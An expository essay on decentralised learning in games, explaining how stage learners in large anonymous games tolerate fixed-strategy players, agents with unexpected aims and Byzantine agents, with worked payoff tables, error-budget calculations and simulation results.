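# Robustness of decentralised learning to agents that play fixed mixed strategies or hold unanticipated utility functions

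## Learners, fixed players and agents with unexpected aims

In decentralised learning, many agents each adjust their behaviour based on their own observations, with no central controller. Commuters learn this way when they try several roads to work and keep using the one that has been quickest. Computers do it when they change their sending rate after delays on a shared network link, and sellers' software does it when it resets prices on online marketplaces. Game theorists have studied such processes since at least 1951. Computer scientists took them up in earnest later, partly because they were designing systems with thousands of users whom nobody could instruct individually.

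Much of the theory of decentralised learning consists of theorems showing that if every agent follows a certain learning rule, the group reaches a stable or good outcome. Real populations seldom meet that condition fully. Some agents stick to a habit and never compare it with alternatives, while others learn but pursue an aim the analyst did not anticipate. In *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) proposed treating both kinds of agent as learners who made a mistake, provided there are few enough of them. Judging that proposal takes a little game theory, most of which one small example can explain.

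### One payoff table

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) use the game below in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
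| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws an action each round instead of choosing one outright. If the row player plays Up with probability *p*, the column player's expected payoff is 1 − *p* from Left and 2*p* from Right. Right is therefore better when *p* exceeds one third.

The best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. At *p* = 0.3, Left earns 0.7 and Right earns 0.6, so Left is the best reply. Right earns only 0.1 less, so it is a 0.1-best reply. An η-best reply is any action whose expected payoff is within η of the highest. Kash and colleagues use this looser definition because an agent may need a very long time to tell two nearly equal actions apart.

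The row player's problem is easier because Down pays exactly 1 more than Up whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply to Down is Left. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone at (Down, Left), so this pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game. If the row player instead plays Down with probability 0.9 and Up with probability 0.1, while the column player stays with Left, the row player earns 1.9 instead of 2 and the column player still has nothing to gain by switching. These strategies form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy alone. Learners who keep sampling other actions usually end up near an equilibrium in this way, rather than exactly at one.

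Learning requires repetition, so the players play this game many times. Theories differ on what they see after each round. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) assumes that the players know the whole table and observe each other's actions. Kash and colleagues require only that an agent know its own past actions and the payoffs that followed. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* (Blum and Mansour) gives the example of a driver who finds out how long today's route took but never how long the alternative would have taken. A column player in that position need not know that a row player exists. It can keep a running average of its payoffs from Left and another from Right, and compare them. The higher average indicates the best reply as long as the row player's mix did not change in the meantime.

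### Three promises

Theorems about learning agents offer at least three different things, and the payoff table separates them.

The individual guarantee concerns how well one learner does for itself. Blum and Mansour describe algorithms that do nearly as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight, however the opponent chooses its actions. The average shortfall, or regret, shrinks toward zero as play goes on.

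The equilibrium guarantee concerns the players' joint play, which in the table would settle at (Down, Left). The welfare guarantee concerns the sum of their payoffs. The payoffs in the four cells sum to 1, 5, 3 and 4, so a rule that maximised welfare would lead the players to (Up, Right), with a total of 5, whereas equilibrium play yields only 3. A result can therefore establish one of these guarantees without another, even when every player learns.

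Guarantees of convergence to equilibrium have received the most attention. Shoham and colleagues noted that most results hold for self-play, where all agents use the same learning procedure, and asked whether anything besides technical convenience justified this restriction. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed that a learning algorithm should, at a minimum, converge to a Nash equilibrium in self-play and learn a best reply to opponents whose mixed strategies are fixed or eventually become fixed. Their algorithm, AWESOME, meets both requirements by testing the opponents' recent actions. While those actions look like a precomputed equilibrium, it plays its own part of that equilibrium. If they look steady but different, it adapts to them, and if they keep shifting, it starts over. Neither guarantee covers a game with two AWESOME learners and one player who never changes strategy, because the game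 is not self-play and each learner faces an opponent that is still adapting.

### What one non-learner changes

If the row player plays Up in every round, for no reason, a column player who learns will move to Right, and the payoffs become 3 and 2, better for both than the equilibrium's 2 and 1. Shoham and colleagues conclude from this that learning cannot be separated from teaching, because the row player's fixed play has trained the column player. The individual promise holds because the column player has found its best reply, and welfare happens to reach its maximum, but the equilibrium promise fails because the row player would gain 1 by switching to Down.

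If the row player is stuck on Down instead, the pair reaches the equilibrium with only one of them learning, but no rule for the column player can bring the total to 5. The most it could reach is 4, and only if the column player gave up its own payoff. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies the general version of this problem. It starts from a learning rule that leads players to welfare-maximising play when all of them use it, then fixes one player on a single action permanently while the rest keep using the rule. It finds that the rule is not robust to that one player.

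Proofs of guarantees for a whole group typically rely on every agent learning, so they no longer work when one does not. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, measure this dependence in two-player zero-sum games. When both players follow a prescribed algorithm, each can predict the other well, and a learner's total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. Tsuchiya and colleagues then add up how far each player deviates from the prescribed strategy in each round. An opponent's total deviation raises the learner's regret bound only by about its square root, but the bound on how far average play lies from equilibrium grows with the total deviation divided by the number of rounds.

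If an opponent plays one fixed mix that differs from the prescribed strategy by the same amount every round, the learner's total regret may grow like the square root of the number of rounds. Its average regret still goes to zero, though more slowly, but the equilibrium bound stops shrinking. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) likewise states that its algorithm can no longer guarantee convergence to equilibrium once players depart from the prescribed actions. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) adds a safeguard against adversarial opponents and proves that the safeguard never activates when everyone follows the algorithm, so the stronger self-play guarantee still holds.

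Replacing one learning algorithm with a fixed mixed strategy can raise prices far above the competitive level. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, buyers want a fixed total quantity and, in the simplest version, the cheaper seller gets all the business. Earlier work showed that prices end up competitive if both sellers use algorithms that meet a strict form of the no-regret standard. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) keeps one such learner and replaces the other with a seller who draws every price from one fixed distribution. With a suitable distribution, prices stay at or above a constant fraction of what a monopolist would charge. The paper proves this only for a small fraction, but its numerical evidence puts the fraction at 0.74 or higher. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes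 suitable distributions as putting a strikingly high probability on very high prices and spreading the rest over lower ones.

The learner in this market earns a good share of the high revenue, and the fixed distribution can be chosen so that neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. Buyers, however, lose the competitive prices that two learners would have given them. The fixed seller's strategy was chosen for profit, which makes it a demanding test, but the learner would respond in the same way to identical prices set out of habit.

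### Four kinds of deviator

A deviator is any agent that does not behave as the analysis assumes. In a town where commuters can take a tunnel or a coast road, an analyst might expect everyone to learn which is faster. The tunnel is currently faster, but one car takes the coast road.

A driver may be a fixed player, an agent that does not learn and always draws its actions from the same mixed strategy. For example, a driver might have taken the coast road two mornings in five for years, regardless of how long the trip takes.

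The driver may instead have an unanticipated utility function, an aim that differs from the one assumed in the analysis. For example, a commuter may try both routes as carefully as anyone else but choose the one with the better view. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a real example from the file-sharing network Gnutella. Users could download files whether or not they shared any, and sharing used bandwidth and carried a risk of lawsuits, so an analyst would expect nobody to share. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these hosts may have enjoyed being the ones who provided everybody else's music.

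A third driver wants the fastest route, like the analyst's ideal commuter, but sometimes misjudges which route that is. Two unlucky mornings in the tunnel last week made the coast road look better than it is. More experience will usually correct such mistakes.

The last possibility is a Byzantine agent, which may change its behaviour every round to do harm. The analyst assumes nothing about how it will behave. The name comes from a computer science problem in which soldiers must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the town, a Byzantine agent would be a driver who tries each day to block whichever road the others have come to rely on.

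| Kind of deviator | Is its behaviour steady? | Does it respond to others? | Does it aim at harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed player | Yes: the actions vary, the probabilities do not | No | No |
| Learner with an unanticipated utility function | Between one revision and the next | Yes, by its own standard | No, though it may cause some |
| Learner who errs now and then | Mostly, with occasional wrong choices | Yes | No |
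| Byzantine agent | Not necessarily | It may, and in any way | The analyst must allow for it |

The car seen on Tuesday is consistent with every row of the table. A long record of choices would help tell the types of agent apart. For example, if the coast road's viewpoint closed, only the commuter who came for the view would have a reason to leave. But agents who see only their own payoffs have no such record and cannot sort their neighbours into types, just as a driver in the tunnel notices only how many cars are there.

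### Counting deviators as errors

That limitation also makes the proposal of Kash and colleagues attractive. The payoff table can describe a game between two large crowds, row players and column players, who meet in fresh random pairs every round. If 90 percent of the row players have learned Down and 10 percent are fixed players who always choose Up, a column player meets Up one time in ten, so on average Left earns 0.9 and Right earns 0.2. The column player's expected payoffs are the same if all the row players have learned Down but each plays Up by mistake one time in ten. The column players would change their best reply only if more than a third of the row players' choices were Up. Fixed players like the one who redirected a lone learner therefore have no effect on what the crowd learns, as long as they are few.

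Kash and colleagues prove their convergence theorem for stage learners, agents that keep one action for a block of rounds and then switch to whichever action gave the highest payoff. The theorem allows a small fraction of agents to choose wrongly in each block. Fixed players and learners with unanticipated aims can count towards that fraction ("we can treat these agents as simply mistaken") if they are sufficiently few and each draws its actions independently from a distribution that stays the same at least until the block ends. Byzantine agents need not meet the second condition, and *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2011), the longer journal version, gives a separate proof for them.

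In some games, "sufficiently few" deviating agents means none. Halpern describes a bargaining game in which every agent receives 2 if all of them stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. A single departure among a thousand agents makes leaving the best reply for everyone else, and adding more agents does not help. In the matching game, by contrast, a third of one crowd could deviate before anything changed. The question is therefore when fixed players and learners with unanticipated utility functions can be treated as a bounded fraction of errors, and how large that fraction can be. Learners are harder to treat this way because they may change their actions whenever the rest of the population does, whereas a fixed player's contribution to the errors stays the same.

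## How a large population learns despite mistakes

The convergence theorem of Kash and colleagues concerns a population so large that one agent's choice has no noticeable effect on anyone else. A few wrong choices therefore change everyone's payoffs only slightly, and an agent that samples its actions for long enough can still identify a good one. The proof uses this to derive a condition on how much error and exploration the population can tolerate while it moves toward equilibrium.

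### The game

A large anonymous game has infinitely many agents, who all choose from the same finite set of actions. An agent's payoff depends on its own action and on ρ, the fraction of agents choosing each action, but not on who those agents are. Payoffs can also vary by chance, as when agents meet a new random partner every round, so the analysis uses the expected payoff of each action against ρ.

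That expected payoff must not jump when ρ shifts slightly. Kash and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by summing the absolute changes in each action's share. If a tenth of a town's drivers move from the tunnel to the coast road, the distance is 0.2, because one share falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1. A shift of distance *d* changes any action's expected payoff by at most *K* times *d*, where *K* is the Lipschitz constant. The theorem does not cover the bargaining game that a single departure overturns, because that game has no such constant.

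In the basic model, all agents share one utility function. An appendix to the 2011 article extends the results to any finite number of types, each with its own utility function, so the theorem also applies to the separate crowds of row players and column players.

Suppose that all agents could see ρ and switched at the same moment to an η-best reply. This would produce a new distribution, to which they would all reply again, and so on. Kash and colleagues call the result an η-best-reply sequence. The sequence converges if the distribution stops changing after finitely many steps, and the final distribution is then an η-Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that, for some η above zero, every such sequence converges, whichever η-best replies the agents pick.

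The two crowds satisfy this assumption. If half of the row players start on Up, a column player earns 1 from Right and 0.5 from Left, so the column players move to Right while the row players move to Down. Left is then the better reply, so the column players switch to it and nobody moves again. This works for any η below 1, because Down always earns a row player 1 more than Up, and Left earns a column player 1 more than Right once all the row players are on Down.

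### Stage learning

Real agents see their own payoffs but not ρ, so Kash and colleagues have them use stage learning, which they credit to Friedman and Shenker (1998), in *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*. Friedman and Shenker wanted to know what counts as reasonable learning when agents know very little about the other players or the payoffs and do not act in step. A stage learner with exploration rate ε does the following:

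1. It picks an action at random.
2. For a stage of about 1/ε² rounds, it plays that action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it tries one of the other actions, each with equal probability.
3. At the end of the stage, it averages the payoffs it received from each action during that stage.
4. It adopts the action with the highest average, discards the old payoffs and returns to step 2.

With ε = 0.05, a stage lasts 400 rounds and the agent explores in about 20 of them. With ε = 0.01, a stage lasts 10,000 rounds and includes about 100 explorations. An agent that explores less often therefore gathers more evidence per stage, but it must wait much longer before acting on that evidence.

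When agents hold one action for a whole stage, the others can learn about behaviour that stays fixed. Standard *Q*-learning, in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, lacks these pauses. According to *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), it can oscillate persistently even in repeated coordination games, because several learners change their behaviour at once. The paper's remedy is much the same as stage learning. Agents hold their policies constant for long "exploration phases", apart from occasional experiments.

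### How the proof works

The first step concerns a single stage, during which everyone's mixed action stays fixed, so the payoffs an agent gets from one action are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of these draws is far from its expected value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average is off by more than 0.1 is at most 27 percent after 100 draws and less than 0.1 percent after 400. Therefore, for any η and any error fraction *e* above zero, an agent with a small enough ε will choose an η-best reply with probability at least 1 − *e*. By the law of large numbers, at least a fraction 1 − *e* of an infinite population does so.

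The remaining agents choose wrongly, and everyone explores, so the actual distribution differs from the one that error-free agents would produce. Kash and colleagues describe this gap using (*e*, ε)-closeness. In the ideal distribution, every agent plays a single action. A distribution is (*e*, ε)-close to the ideal one if it can result from up to a fraction *e* of agents switching to any other action and everyone then exploring with probability at most ε. The relation is asymmetric because exploration can spread a population that all plays the same action across several actions, but cannot reverse that spread.

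The errors shift the distribution by a distance of at most 2*e*, since each agent who switches lowers one action's share and raises another's. Exploration adds at most 2ε for the same reason. So the total distance is at most 2(*e* + ε), and no action's expected payoff changes by more than 2*K*(*e* + ε).

The proof then requires *e* + ε to be less than η/(8*K*), which keeps every payoff change below η/4. If an action is worse than the best reply to the ideal distribution by more than η, it is still worse than that same reply by more than η/2 in the actual population, because each of the two payoffs changes by less than η/4. An agent who finds an η/2-best reply to the actual population has therefore found an η-best reply to the ideal distribution.

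This condition sets the error budget, the largest total of errors and exploration for which the theorem still holds. The two crowds have *K* = 1 and allow any η below 1, so their budget is just under one eighth. The column players would change their best reply only at one third. The condition is sufficient for convergence, but a game may still converge with a considerably larger total.

The last step links the stages by induction. In the first stage the actual and ideal distributions are identical, because agents choose uniformly at random and exploration leaves a uniform distribution unchanged. If the actual distribution is (*e*, ε)-close to the ideal one in a given stage, at least a fraction 1 − *e* of agents learn an η-best reply to the ideal distribution. Correcting the other agents' choices and removing the exploration would give the next distribution in an η-best-reply sequence, and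 the actual population is again (*e*, ε)-close to it.

Errors do not accumulate across stages in this argument, because learners judge each stage by that stage's payoffs alone. An agent who chose wrongly in one stage has the same chance as anyone else of choosing well in the next. The proof also does not depend on where the errors come from, so Kash and colleagues can include fixed players in the fraction *e*.

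Because the best-reply sequence converges, the population gets close to an η-Nash equilibrium after finitely many stages and stays close. Its actual play is an approximate equilibrium with a somewhat looser tolerance, which depends on η, *e*, ε and *K*. This holds for the large majority of agents, but the erring fraction may lose much more, since the theorem places no limit on how bad their actions are.

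### Why more agents do not slow learning down

All agents sample at the same time, so the length of a stage depends on how many trials one agent needs, not on the number of agents. The number of stages equals the number of best replies in the sequence, which is usually small. If the starting distribution and every unanimous distribution each have a unique best reply, the population moves together from one action to another and never returns to an action it has left, so the sequence has at most as many best replies as there are actions.

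Kash and colleagues contrast stage learning with methods whose running time depends heavily on the number of agents. Multiagent versions of *Q*-learning must try every combination of actions many times, and 30 agents with two actions each already have more than a billion combinations. A method by Marden and colleagues lets agents explore without stages, but its guarantee holds only if they explore so rarely that they essentially do so one at a time. Stage learning lets a fixed share of the population explore in every round.

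With finitely many agents, there is always some chance that they all err in the same stage. Kash and colleagues state that essentially the same result holds with extra error terms, but only for most rounds. Yardim, Cayci and He (2025), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, study a different learning rule for *N* agents who see only their own noisy payoffs. They bound the most that an agent could gain by changing strategy alone. After *T* rounds, the bound is the sum of a term proportional to *N*^(3/4)/√*T* and a term proportional to 1/*N*^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

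If the population becomes 16 times larger, the second term halves, but keeping the first term at the same level takes 64 times as many rounds. The first term stops growing with *N* if agents also observe the payoffs their other actions would have given. These are upper bounds, so the learning rule may do better in practice, but they show that a guarantee for an infinite population does not automatically carry over to a finite one without extra learning time.

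Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, study potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategies. They modify a learning rule that can take exponentially long to converge. The modified rule converges in time roughly proportional to the number of players, even when players enter and leave during the game.

### When simultaneous best replies settle down

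The theorem's strongest assumption is that best-reply sequences converge when everyone moves at once. This can easily fail in the town with two roads. If the drivers learn that the tunnel was faster and all switch to it at once, the tunnel jams and the coast road is faster in the next stage, so they all switch back.

*Learning to Play Network Games* (Greenwald, 1999) discusses the same pattern in a puzzle about a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. If the bar was quiet last week, everyone's best reply is to go, and if it was crowded, everyone's best reply is to stay at home, so attendance swings for ever. In Greenwald's simulations, agents who kept balancing exploration against playing their best-known action typically reached an equilibrium, so other kinds of learning can succeed where best-reply dynamics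 fail.

Yardim and colleagues cover many of these congestion problems by assuming that actions become less rewarding, on average, as more agents choose them. Their agents adjust their probabilities gradually instead of jumping to the best action, so they can settle on a split between the roads. Stage learners choose a single action for each stage, and the theorem concerns equilibria in which agents can play a single action. Kash and colleagues suggest that updating only some of the time might help where best replies oscillate. They also report some success at rock-paper-scissors when agents could choose from a finite list of mixed strategies.

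Drawing payoffs at random is one way to judge how common convergence is. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (Wiese and Heinrich, 2020) shows that the share of random games in which best replies converge goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. In that result players move one at a time, which often makes convergence easier than when they move together. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that in two-player random potential games with enough actions, simultaneous best replies quickly end up alternating between two states. In the paper's simulations with three or more players, they usually reach equilibrium.

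A short calculation gives a similar result for a crowd whose members meet in random pairs and share one randomly drawn payoff table. Each action is equally likely to have any action as its best reply. If everyone starts on the same randomly chosen action, the crowd reaches an action that is a best reply to itself about 26 percent of the time with 20 actions and about 12 percent with 100. Otherwise, it cycles between actions.

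How often best replies cycle depends heavily on the structure of the payoffs, however. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, find that when two players take turns, longer cycles disappear if both always receive the same payoff. In random symmetric games, by contrast, the expected number of cycles grows with the number of actions, while the expected number of pure equilibria stays below two. Karelas and colleagues also cite simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which a game's best-reply cycles predicted whether several other learning rules would converge. The assumption is therefore relevant beyond stage learning.

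Kash and colleagues assume that best replies converge, and they do not expect their theorem to cover arbitrary games. They are writing for designers of distributed systems, who can choose the rules, and they list several useful kinds of game that meet the assumption. These include games that can be solved by repeatedly ruling out dominated actions, and models of congestion control and of routing between internet providers. Designers often make the stronger assumption that every agent has an action that is best whatever the others do.

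### What happened in simulations

The theorem guarantees convergence for a small enough ε, but a very small ε would make stages impractically long. Kash and colleagues therefore simulated several games to see how much exploration learners could tolerate. None of the simulated populations included players with permanently fixed strategies or learners with unanticipated utility functions, so the simulations mainly test whether learners can cope with their own mistakes.

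In the 2011 version of the contribution game, agents meet in random pairs and choose an effort from 0 to 19. An agent who contributes *x* and meets a partner who contributes *y* receives 4*xy* − (*x* − 5)³. A population that starts with uniformly random choices contributes 9.5 on average, and the best reply to that is 9. Once everyone plays 9, the best reply is 8, and 8 is a best reply to itself. Against a population playing 9, an effort of 8 earns 261, only 1 more than an effort of 9. During the first stage, when partners' efforts vary widely, each extra unit of a partner's effort raises the payoff from playing 9 by 36, so a learner needs many observations to compare efforts with similar payoffs.

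The simulated learners explored with probability 0.05, so a stage of 400 rounds would have let them try each of the other 19 actions only about once. Kash and colleagues therefore used stages of 2,500 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs for each population size.

| Agents | Behaviour of stage learners in the contribution game |
|---|---|
| 2 | Chaotic, as agents kept making mistakes and replying to each other's mistakes |
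| 10 | Successful learning, but with frequent mistakes and poor choices |
| 100 | Quick convergence to efforts near 8, with few significant mistakes |

Populations of up to 5,000 agents gave results similar to those with 100. One agent's mistake changes half of a two-agent population but only a hundredth of a population of 100, and the theorem relies on this effect. Two no-regret learning algorithms that the theorem does not cover also converged in this game, though somewhat more slowly.

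Convergence took about 10,000 rounds with random partners. Kash and colleagues then based each agent's payoff on the average contribution of all the others, so that a single observation reflected the whole population. This let them make the stages ten times shorter, while the number of stages needed stayed about the same. Mistakes became rare, and exploration accounted for almost all of the remaining distance from equilibrium. Better information thus reduces how much of the tolerable error comes from the learners themselves.

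Another simulation imitated the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), by which computers adjust how fast they send data. Ninety agents chose sending rates from 0 to 10 on a shared link with an average capacity of 5 per agent. Thirty of them also shared a second link with an average capacity of 2 per agent, and another thirty shared one with an average capacity of 4. In the only equilibrium, the three groups send at rates of 2, 4 and 9. With ε = 0.01 and stages of 50,000 rounds, the first two groups learned their rates, but a small fraction of the last group kept alternating between 9 and 10.

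Exploration caused this. When a few agents try lower rates, they free some capacity, and a few others then do better by sending at 10. Once a noticeable number do so, 9 is better again. Demand exactly equals capacity at equilibrium, so a tiny change in what others send can have a large effect on payoffs. Kash and colleagues acknowledge that the game, strictly speaking, violates their continuity requirement, but play still stayed close to equilibrium. This suggests that in a population with real non-learners, even 1 percent of unusual choices can change the best reply when payoffs are this sensitive.

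The most realistic test used a scrip system, in which agents pay one another for services in an internal currency. Whether an agent should offer to work depends on how much money it has, so this is not a large anonymous game and ordinary stage learning does not suit it. Kash and colleagues used a variant in which each agent estimates how often it will want service and how often others will choose it as a provider, then computes its best policy for the next stage. Populations of 10 and 100 agents both learned effectively with stages of 200 rounds per agent.

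Having half the agents use stages of 222 rounds instead made no significant difference. The two groups drift out of step and almost realign after about ten stages, so agents often see others change policy partway through their own stage. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) similarly reports that two learners whose phases did not line up were at equilibrium in over 98 percent of trials after about 40,000 rounds. However, Greenwald found that learners who rely on recent payoffs need not reach a Nash equilibrium when play is extremely asynchronous.

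Kash and colleagues also tested churn, the arrival and departure of agents, in the scrip system. At the end of each period they replaced 10 percent of the agents with newcomers who started with random strategies, and this had essentially no effect on convergence. This simulation is the closest to a population with non-learners, because in any one stage a tenth of the agents may be following strategies they have not learned. It is only an indirect test, however, because a newcomer can correct a poor strategy after a single stage and a fixed player never does.

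## Counting fixed players among the mistakes

Kash and colleagues count fixed players among the mistaken learners. The theorem allows a fraction *e* of the agents to choose arbitrary actions in every stage. If each fixed player keeps the same mixed strategy throughout a stage, and there are few enough of them to fit within *e*, the remaining agents should learn as the theorem predicts, even though the fixed players repeat their mistake in every stage.

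### One budget for every kind of error

In the original proof, *e* covers only learners whose samples misled them. If a fraction *f* of the population is fixed and a further fraction *m* consists of learners who chose wrongly, then *e* = *f* + *m*, and the condition for convergence becomes

*f* + *m* + ε < η/(8*K*).

The induction needs a small change because it started with the actual distribution equal to the ideal one, and fixed players make the two differ from the first round. But they shift the distribution by at most 2*f*, which the condition already allows for. Fixed players also do not explore, whereas the definition of (*e*, ε)-closeness assumes that every agent explores. The proof still holds because it uses the definition only to bound the distance between the two distributions, and in any round at most a fraction *f* + *m* + ε of the agents depart from the ideal.

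Learners can reduce ε and *m* by exploring less and sampling for longer, which takes more time, but they cannot reduce *f*. If fixed players alone exceed η/(8*K*), the theorem no longer covers the population.

Churn uses part of the same budget, because Kash and colleagues count newly arrived agents, who start with a random action, among those who erred in the last stage. If newcomers replace 3 percent of the population in each stage, they use at most 3 percent of the budget however long the process runs, because each group has learned by the time the next arrives. If some newcomers were fixed players who never left, *f* would grow from stage to stage.

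When agents have different utility functions, the limit applies within each type. Suppose that the matching game has equal numbers of row and column players, and that a fifth of all agents are fixed, with fixed row players always choosing Up and fixed column players always choosing Left. If the fixed agents are spread evenly between the two types, a fifth of the row players always choose Up, and the column players still do best with Left. If all the fixed agents are row players, two fifths of the row players always choose Up, and the column players switch to Right.

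### A game with three actions

A slightly larger game shows how much the budget allows. Agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses A, B or C. The table gives an agent's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its partner's.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Average payoffs depend only on the share *a* of agents playing A. B earns 0.4 + 0.6*a*, C earns 0.6 − 0.6*a*, and A earns nothing. When everyone starts at random, *a* is one third, so B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.4, and the agents move to B. Now nobody plays A, so B earns 0.4 and C earns 0.6, and the agents move to C. The payoffs then stay the same, so C is the equilibrium.

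At every step, the best reply's payoff is 0.2 higher than the second-best reply's. Any η below 0.2 therefore leaves only one η-best reply at each step, and the sequence must go from B to C and stop. A shift of distance *d* in the distribution changes *a* by at most *d*/2 and a payoff by at most 0.3*d*, so *K* = 0.3. With η = 0.16, the error budget is 0.16/(8 × 0.3) = 0.16/2.4, or about 6.7 percent of the population.

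If learners explore 1 percent of the time and another 1 percent of agents make learning mistakes, about 4.7 percent of agents can be fixed players. At that exploration rate, a stage lasts 10,000 rounds and a learner tries each of its other two actions about 50 times. That is plenty in this game to keep mistakes far below the 1 percent allowed. Accommodating 6 percent fixed players leaves less than 0.7 percent for exploration and mistakes combined. If exploration is cut to 0.3 percent to fit, a stage lasts more than 111,000 rounds.

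The theorem as Kash and colleagues state it is even stricter. It applies both supporting lemmas at η/2, which halves the budget to 3.3 percent and allows only 1.3 percent fixed players. Their proof needs the halved tolerance only where agents learn a reply to the actual population, so it also works with the larger budget.

### How many fixed players the learners can withstand

We can calculate the true limit from the payoffs and compare it with the budget. We ignore exploration and learning mistakes and suppose that all fixed players choose A. In the first stage more than a third of the population plays A, so the learners move to B. The share playing A is then *f*, and C is better than B if 0.6 − 0.6*f* exceeds 0.4 + 0.6*f*, which means *f* must be less than one sixth. If it is, the learners move on to C and stay there. Above one sixth, they remain at B.

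If the fixed players instead choose among the three actions with equal probability, those playing A in any round make up *f*/3 of the population. The learners then reach C as long as less than half of the population is fixed. In general, fixed players who choose A with probability *q* keep learners away from C only if *qf* exceeds 1/6.

| How the fixed players play | Learners reach C if the fixed share is below |
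|---|---|
| Always A | 1/6 |
| A half of the time | 1/3 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1/2 |
| A at most one time in six | No limit |

The budget of 6.7 percent is thus sufficient but conservative, and the fraction of fixed players that learners can tolerate depends on which mixture those players use. Some fixed players even help, because if more than half of the population always plays B or C, so few agents play A in the first stage that the learners skip B and go straight to C.

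Restoring 1 percent exploration to the calculation barely changes the worst case. Half of the exploratory trials use A, which lowers the limit from 16.7 to about 16.2 percent. Learning mistakes do not lower it, because A has a payoff of zero in every meeting and no learner who has tried B would mistake A for the best action.

The gap between 6.7 percent and one sixth comes from two reductions. Choosing η = 0.16 instead of 0.2 lowers the limit by a fifth. The proof then keeps half of η in reserve so that the learners can still detect a clear difference, which halves what is left. The proof's worst-case assumption does not add to the gap, because fixed players on A do raise the payoff of B and lower that of C at the same rate.

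The reserve is useful because fixed players use up the budget directly and also make learning mistakes more likely. When 15 percent of the population always plays A, C is still the best reply, but its advantage over B shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, a learner needs on the order of a hundred times as many trials to detect a difference a tenth as large, so learners could reach C only with very long stages.

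Game theorists can measure the worst-case limit with *p*-dominance. *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021), following earlier work, defines an action as *p*-dominant if it is a best reply whenever others adopt it with probability at least *p*. C is 5/6-dominant because it is still a best reply when five sixths of the population play it, even if all the rest play A.

Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, count players instead. They define the resilience of a set of strategies as the largest number of players who can defect, in any way, while every player's assigned strategy remains a best reply. With 100 agents in the three-action game, everyone playing C has a resilience of 16. The other 84 are the critical mass, Kalai and Kalai's term for the number of players who must adopt C before it is best for everyone, whatever the rest do.

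These measures cannot produce the limit of one half for fixed players who mix uniformly, because they are based on the most damaging behaviour. An analyst who knows only how many players are fixed has to assume that behaviour too, but one who also knows how they play can often allow for many more of them.

Both measures also concern whether C remains a best reply once agents play it, not whether learners reach C. In this game, the same comparison between B and C answers both questions. In games with a longer sequence of best replies, learners can get stuck at whichever step has the smallest advantage for the fixed players to overcome.

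### When the same agents err every time

The agents who make ordinary learning mistakes change from stage to stage, while fixed players are the same agents throughout. This does not affect the theorem, because the proof counts errors separately in each stage and payoffs do not depend on which agents make them.

However, fixed players and learners may choose different wrong actions. Learners usually confuse actions with similar payoffs, so in the three-action game they mistakenly play B instead of C, or C instead of B. These mistakes do not affect anyone else, since B and C have the same effect on a partner. A fixed player can keep playing A, which no learner would choose after trying the alternatives. The theorem covers this case because it allows any wrong action, but simulations in which only learners make errors may overstate how robust a population with fixed players would be.

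In a small group, persistence can change the outcome completely. Kash and colleagues simulated three agents in a game that works like a ladder. When all three are on the same rung, the best reply is the next rung up, and the top rung is an equilibrium. One agent's mistake sends the group back to the bottom. With the top rung at 39, best replies without errors would typically take 41 stages, but stage learners needed about 247 on average.

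The three learners reached the top only because their mistakes were temporary. If one of them instead always stayed at the bottom, on rung 0, the other two could never settle at the top, however accurately they learned. When one of those two is at the top, the other earns 1 by going to rung 0 and nothing on any other rung.

Temporary mistakes can also be very damaging when it matters who makes them. In *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Penna (2012) studied players who fail to choose their best reply with probability at most *p* whenever they update. They constructed games in which perfect best replies reach the only equilibrium whatever order the players move in, but play with mistakes is unlikely ever to reach it, even when *p* is exponentially small in the number of players.

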